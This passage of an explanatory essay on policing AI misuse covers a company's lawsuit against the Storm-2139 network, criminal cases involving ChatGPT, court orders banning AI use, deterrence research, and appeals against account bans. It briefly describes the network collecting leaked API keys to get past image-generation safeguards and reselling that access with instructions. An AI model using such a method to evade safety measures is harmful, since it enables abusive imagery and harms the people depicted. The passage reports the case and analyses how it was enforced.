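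The counts also leave out cases in which police never contact the provider, for example because they find the chats on a suspect's phone or don't know about the abuser. They exclude national security demands too, which OpenAI is allowed to report only as a range (0 to 249 in late 2025).

OpenAI made 126,597 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, about 160 times the number of these requests. The reports are no better than the requests as a measure of misuse, because they cover one kind of offence and their number depends on how hard the company looks for it.

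### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft says its staff noticed in July 2024 that someone was using a customer's stolen API key to make sexualised images of celebrities. They cancelled the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board. The company linked the keys to a network it calls Storm-2139. Its members allegedly collected keys that customers had left on public websites, used them to get into AI services including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and sold the access to others with instructions for making forbidden images.

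Banning accounts was little use in this case because the accounts belonged to innocent customers. Microsoft instead sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. Its proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025) relies on laws against hacking, racketeering, trademark abuse and bypassing copy protection, none of which was written for AI.

The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that Microsoft could then redirect the site's traffic to its own servers, and that it was also allowed to gather evidence sooner than usual. After the court papers became public in January 2025, some members of the group published personal information about Microsoft's lawyers, while others emailed the lawyers to blame each other. One informant claimed that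 one service had more than 3,500 users.

In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) adds that the company had identified two more people, in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Microsoft dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois for the same reason, but kept the right to refile them. By May it was referring suspects to police in the US and other countries.

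No arrest or conviction appears to have followed. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a public list of its operations, describes the seizure but mentions no arrests in this case. The list does record the outcome of another case from late 2024, against a group that sold phishing kits. An Egyptian court sentenced members of that group to two to three years in prison in February 2026.

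The lawsuit still achieved more than bans could have, since a provider cannot seize a website or obtain evidence from other companies on its own authority. Seizures can also reduce abuse. By Microsoft's own estimate, fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60 percent after it took over the infrastructure of Storm-1152, a group that had created about 750 million fake Microsoft accounts. But few AI start-ups could afford such a case. The claims against the four named people also remain allegations, and a defendant in Iran can ignore an American judgment.

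### Criminal convictions

Few criminal cases have focused on the use of a chatbot. One of the first was in Japan, where Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old with no training in computing, used several chatbots to write malicious software. In October 2024 a Tokyo court gave him a suspended three-year sentence, although the program is not known to have caused any damage.

Lopez (2026) reports in *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT* that a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida used ChatGPT to plan the kidnapping, rape and murder of his former girlfriend. OpenAI provided the first lead by alerting the FBI, which brought in local investigators. The man had also been harassing the woman by phone and on social media, according to the Ukrainian news site Internetua. He pleaded guilty, and in August 2026 a court gave him eight years' probation. He may not contact her or own a weapon, and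 must wear an electronic tag for two years. With only an account ban, he would have faced none of these restrictions, and the woman might never have learned of the danger.

The same month, a 23-year-old man in Nebraska received 121 months in federal prison for an armed bank robbery he had planned with ChatGPT (Agbo, 2026, *23-year-old man jailed 121 months for bank robbery planned with ChatGPT*). Police discovered the chatbot's role when they searched his phone (Karlsson, 2026, *23-åring använde AI för att planera bankrån*). The advice does not seem to have helped him much, since he robbed the bank without a mask (Stuttgarter Zeitung, *Überfall geht schief*).

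All three men broke laws that would have applied without AI. Most banned users may not have committed any crime, since it is generally legal to sign up from an unsupported country or ask a model for something its developer forbids. Police and courts therefore could not replace most of the enforcement that providers do.

Some American officials want heavier sentences when a criminal uses AI. In February 2024 Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said that federal prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences where AI had made an offence significantly more dangerous. In November 2025 Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which would raise the maximum penalties for several kinds of fraud committed with AI.

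Monaco's test is better than an automatic increase in sentence because it depends on what the AI contributed. If a fraudster uses a model to imitate the voices of 10,000 victims' relatives, the AI has made the crime much larger. A bank robber who gets poor advice from a chatbot is no more dangerous than one who gets it from a friend. As more people use AI for everything they write, an automatic increase would apply to almost every fraud and would no longer distinguish the worst ones.

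### Court orders that limit AI use

Courts can also restrict what an offender does after conviction. In February 2024 an English court banned Anthony Dover, who had made more than 1,000 indecent images of children, from using AI generation tools for five years without police permission. The order covered text-to-image generators and "nudifying" websites, and named the open-weight image model Stable Diffusion. Breaking such an order is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Unlike an account ban, the order applies to every provider and to models on the offender's own computer.

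Enforcing the order is harder. Providers do not routinely receive a list of people under such orders, so Dover could probably have opened an account without anyone noticing. Police have to inspect his devices or rely on monitoring software. They could send his name to AI companies, but each company would then hold sensitive criminal records and would need to verify every user's identity to use them.

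American courts impose similar limits through supervised release, a period of supervision after prison. When the hacker Kevin Mitnick left prison in 2000, he could not use a computer or the internet for three years without permission. Under federal law, such conditions may not restrict liberty more than reasonably necessary, and a judge can relax them later.

The US Supreme Court limited states' power to ban people convicted of crimes from social networks in *Packingham v. North Carolina* in 2017. Lester Packingham, a registered sex offender, had posted on Facebook to celebrate the dismissal of a traffic ticket. North Carolina convicted him under a law that barred registered sex offenders from social networks open to children. The Court struck the law down because it blocked far too much lawful speech, including speech by people who had finished their sentences. It said a state could still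 pass narrower laws, such as a ban on contacting children online.

US federal appeals courts disagree about how far judges may restrict internet and computer use by people under supervision. In 2019 one rejected a near-total internet ban as a condition of release, while in 2020 another upheld computer restrictions, partly because they would end with the sentence. No American court appears to have settled how far a judge may restrict the use of AI. A complete ban would be increasingly hard to obey, because search engines, phones and office software now include AI. An order against using image generators, or against using AI to write code, is easier to justify for someone whose crime involved it, and easier for a probation officer to check.

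### What deters people

In the earlier ban-cost example, doubling an abuser's chance of being punished had the same effect as doubling the punishment. Real offenders seem to respond more to the chance of punishment than to its severity. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed decades of research in 2013 and concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters crime much better than long sentences do. One explanation is that people who break the law tend to give little weight to the distant future, so the tenth year of a prison term hardly affects their decision to offend.

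That is a reason to doubt that heavier sentences for AI crimes would achieve much while so few offenders are caught. It is less clearly a reason to favour bans, which may be swift and likely but which the abuser can often get around within minutes. Probation trials also suggest that speed and certainty are not always enough. In a 2009 trial in Hawaii, jailing people on probation for a few days whenever they broke a rule cut new arrests by about half, but a later trial in four other states found no significant reduction.

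The closest evidence on computer crime concerns "booters", websites that let customers pay to knock other people offline. In 2019, Ben Collier and colleagues at Cambridge compared several police actions against them. Sentencing individual operators had at most a brief effect on the number of attacks. After the FBI took down 15 booter sites at once, attacks fell for about ten weeks. The cheapest measure, search adverts bought by Britain's National Crime Agency, may have worked best. The adverts told people who looked for booters that using one was illegal, and attacks on British targets stopped growing for months while attacks on American ones continued to rise. Many booter customers were teenagers, who may be easier to deter than professional criminals. An AI provider could similarly warn first-time offenders that a request appears illegal and that police can obtain their chats.

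Research on social media has found that bans have mixed effects on later behaviour. In 2017 Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied Reddit's closure of two hateful forums. Many of the forums' users left Reddit, and those who stayed used at least 80 percent less hate speech. In 2021 Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed two other Reddit communities that had moved to their own websites. Both became much less active, though members of one grew more hostile.

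These results probably overstate how well bans would work for AI. People who spread hate lose most of their audience when they move to an obscure site, but someone writing malware needs no audience, so an equally capable model elsewhere is just as good. Bans from AI services are therefore likely to displace more abuse than bans from social networks do. Researchers could test this if providers gave them anonymised data on accounts linked to previously banned users.

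### How a ban compares with a conviction

A criminal court must follow procedures that no AI provider has to match:

| | OpenAI and Anthropic | Criminal court |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of proof | No published standard | Proof beyond reasonable doubt |
| Notice | Sometimes a warning, often only a notice of the ban | Formal charges before trial |
| Reasons | Vary in detail; OpenAI "may" give them | The charges and verdict identify the offence |
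| Appeal | To the company's own staff | To a higher court |
| Proportionality | Lighter sanctions are available, at the company's discretion | Legal maximums and, in many systems, sentencing guidelines |
| Duration | Usually no end date | Usually a fixed term |
| Return | After a successful appeal | When the sentence ends, sometimes under supervision |

A low standard of proof is defensible when the penalty is small. A provider that suspects someone of building malware cannot wait until it is certain. The process after a ban is harder to defend. According to Anthropic's appeals page, the company's Safeguards team both enforces its rules and handles appeals. OpenAI's *Transparency & Content Moderation* says only that the company "may" explain its decision, though it does weigh the severity of a violation and the user's record. In *Account Deactivated*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, a staff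 member told a user whose appeal had failed without explanation to appeal again, but could not say how long this would take. The user replied that the system would not allow another appeal.

Explaining a ban has practical as well as moral value. In 2019 Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert found that Reddit users who received an explanation when moderators deleted their posts were less likely to have later posts deleted. Companies fear that explanations will teach abusers how to avoid detection, but they can describe the offence without revealing how they found it. An honest customer who was told that their account had been used to write malware between May 3 and 5 would realize that someone had stolen the password.

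OpenAI aims to review appeals from British users within ten business days, according to its *UK Online Safety Act*. Users can also start an informal dispute process, and either side can go to arbitration if the issue is not resolved within 60 days, according to OpenAI's *Informal Dispute Resolutions*. The arbitrator is independent but would mostly consider whether OpenAI had kept to its contract, which gives the company wide discretion. In the EU, the Digital Services Act lets users of online platforms take some disputes to certified independent bodies, but Anthropic treats only some features of Claude as covered by the Act.

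Appeals appear to need outside scrutiny. Anthropic reported that it received 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3 percent. In the next six months the share rose to almost 11 percent. Anthropic may have made more mistakes in 2026 or become more willing to correct them. An independent reviewer could find out by re-examining a random sample of failed appeals.

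### Who should review a ban?

Leaving enforcement to companies has advantages. A provider can stop an attack in minutes, while even Microsoft's emergency court order required lawyers, evidence and a judge. A banned user keeps their freedom, gets no criminal record and can usually try another company. Courts also could not handle the volume. If judges spent 15 minutes on each of the 11.4 million bans Anthropic issued in the first half of 2026, the work would occupy more than 3,000 of them full-time.

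Reviewing only the failed appeals would be far more manageable. Anthropic rejected or had yet to grant about 356,000 appeals in that period. At 15 minutes each, these would require about 100 full-time reviewers, and fewer if users had to pay a small refundable fee or show that the ban had harmed them.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court told judges to decide how much procedure a government decision needs by weighing how much the person stands to lose, how far extra safeguards would reduce mistakes, and how much those safeguards would burden the government. The Court allowed the government to stop a man's disability benefits before a full hearing, partly because he could have one later. This rule does not bind private companies, but the reasoning suits them. A provider should be able to suspend an account immediately and hear the user's side afterwards.

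By the same test, someone who loses a free chat account needs little more than a clear reason and a prompt review. A company whose 60 employees all lose access has a much stronger claim to an independent hearing, as does a security firm removed from a special access programme that its business depends on. The claim is strongest if other providers copy the ban or a government orders it, because the user then can't switch to another provider.

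Facebook has tried independent review on a small scale. It suspended Donald Trump indefinitely in January 2021, and its Oversight Board, a panel that the company funds but does not control, reviewed the decision that May. The board upheld the suspension but objected that it had no end date and no conditions for return. Facebook then set a term of two years and restored the account in early 2023. The board hears too few cases to handle hundreds of thousands of appeals, but a similar panel for AI could set rules for ordinary reviewers to apply. It could start by deciding which violations deserve a permanent ban and which users should get a date when they can apply to return.
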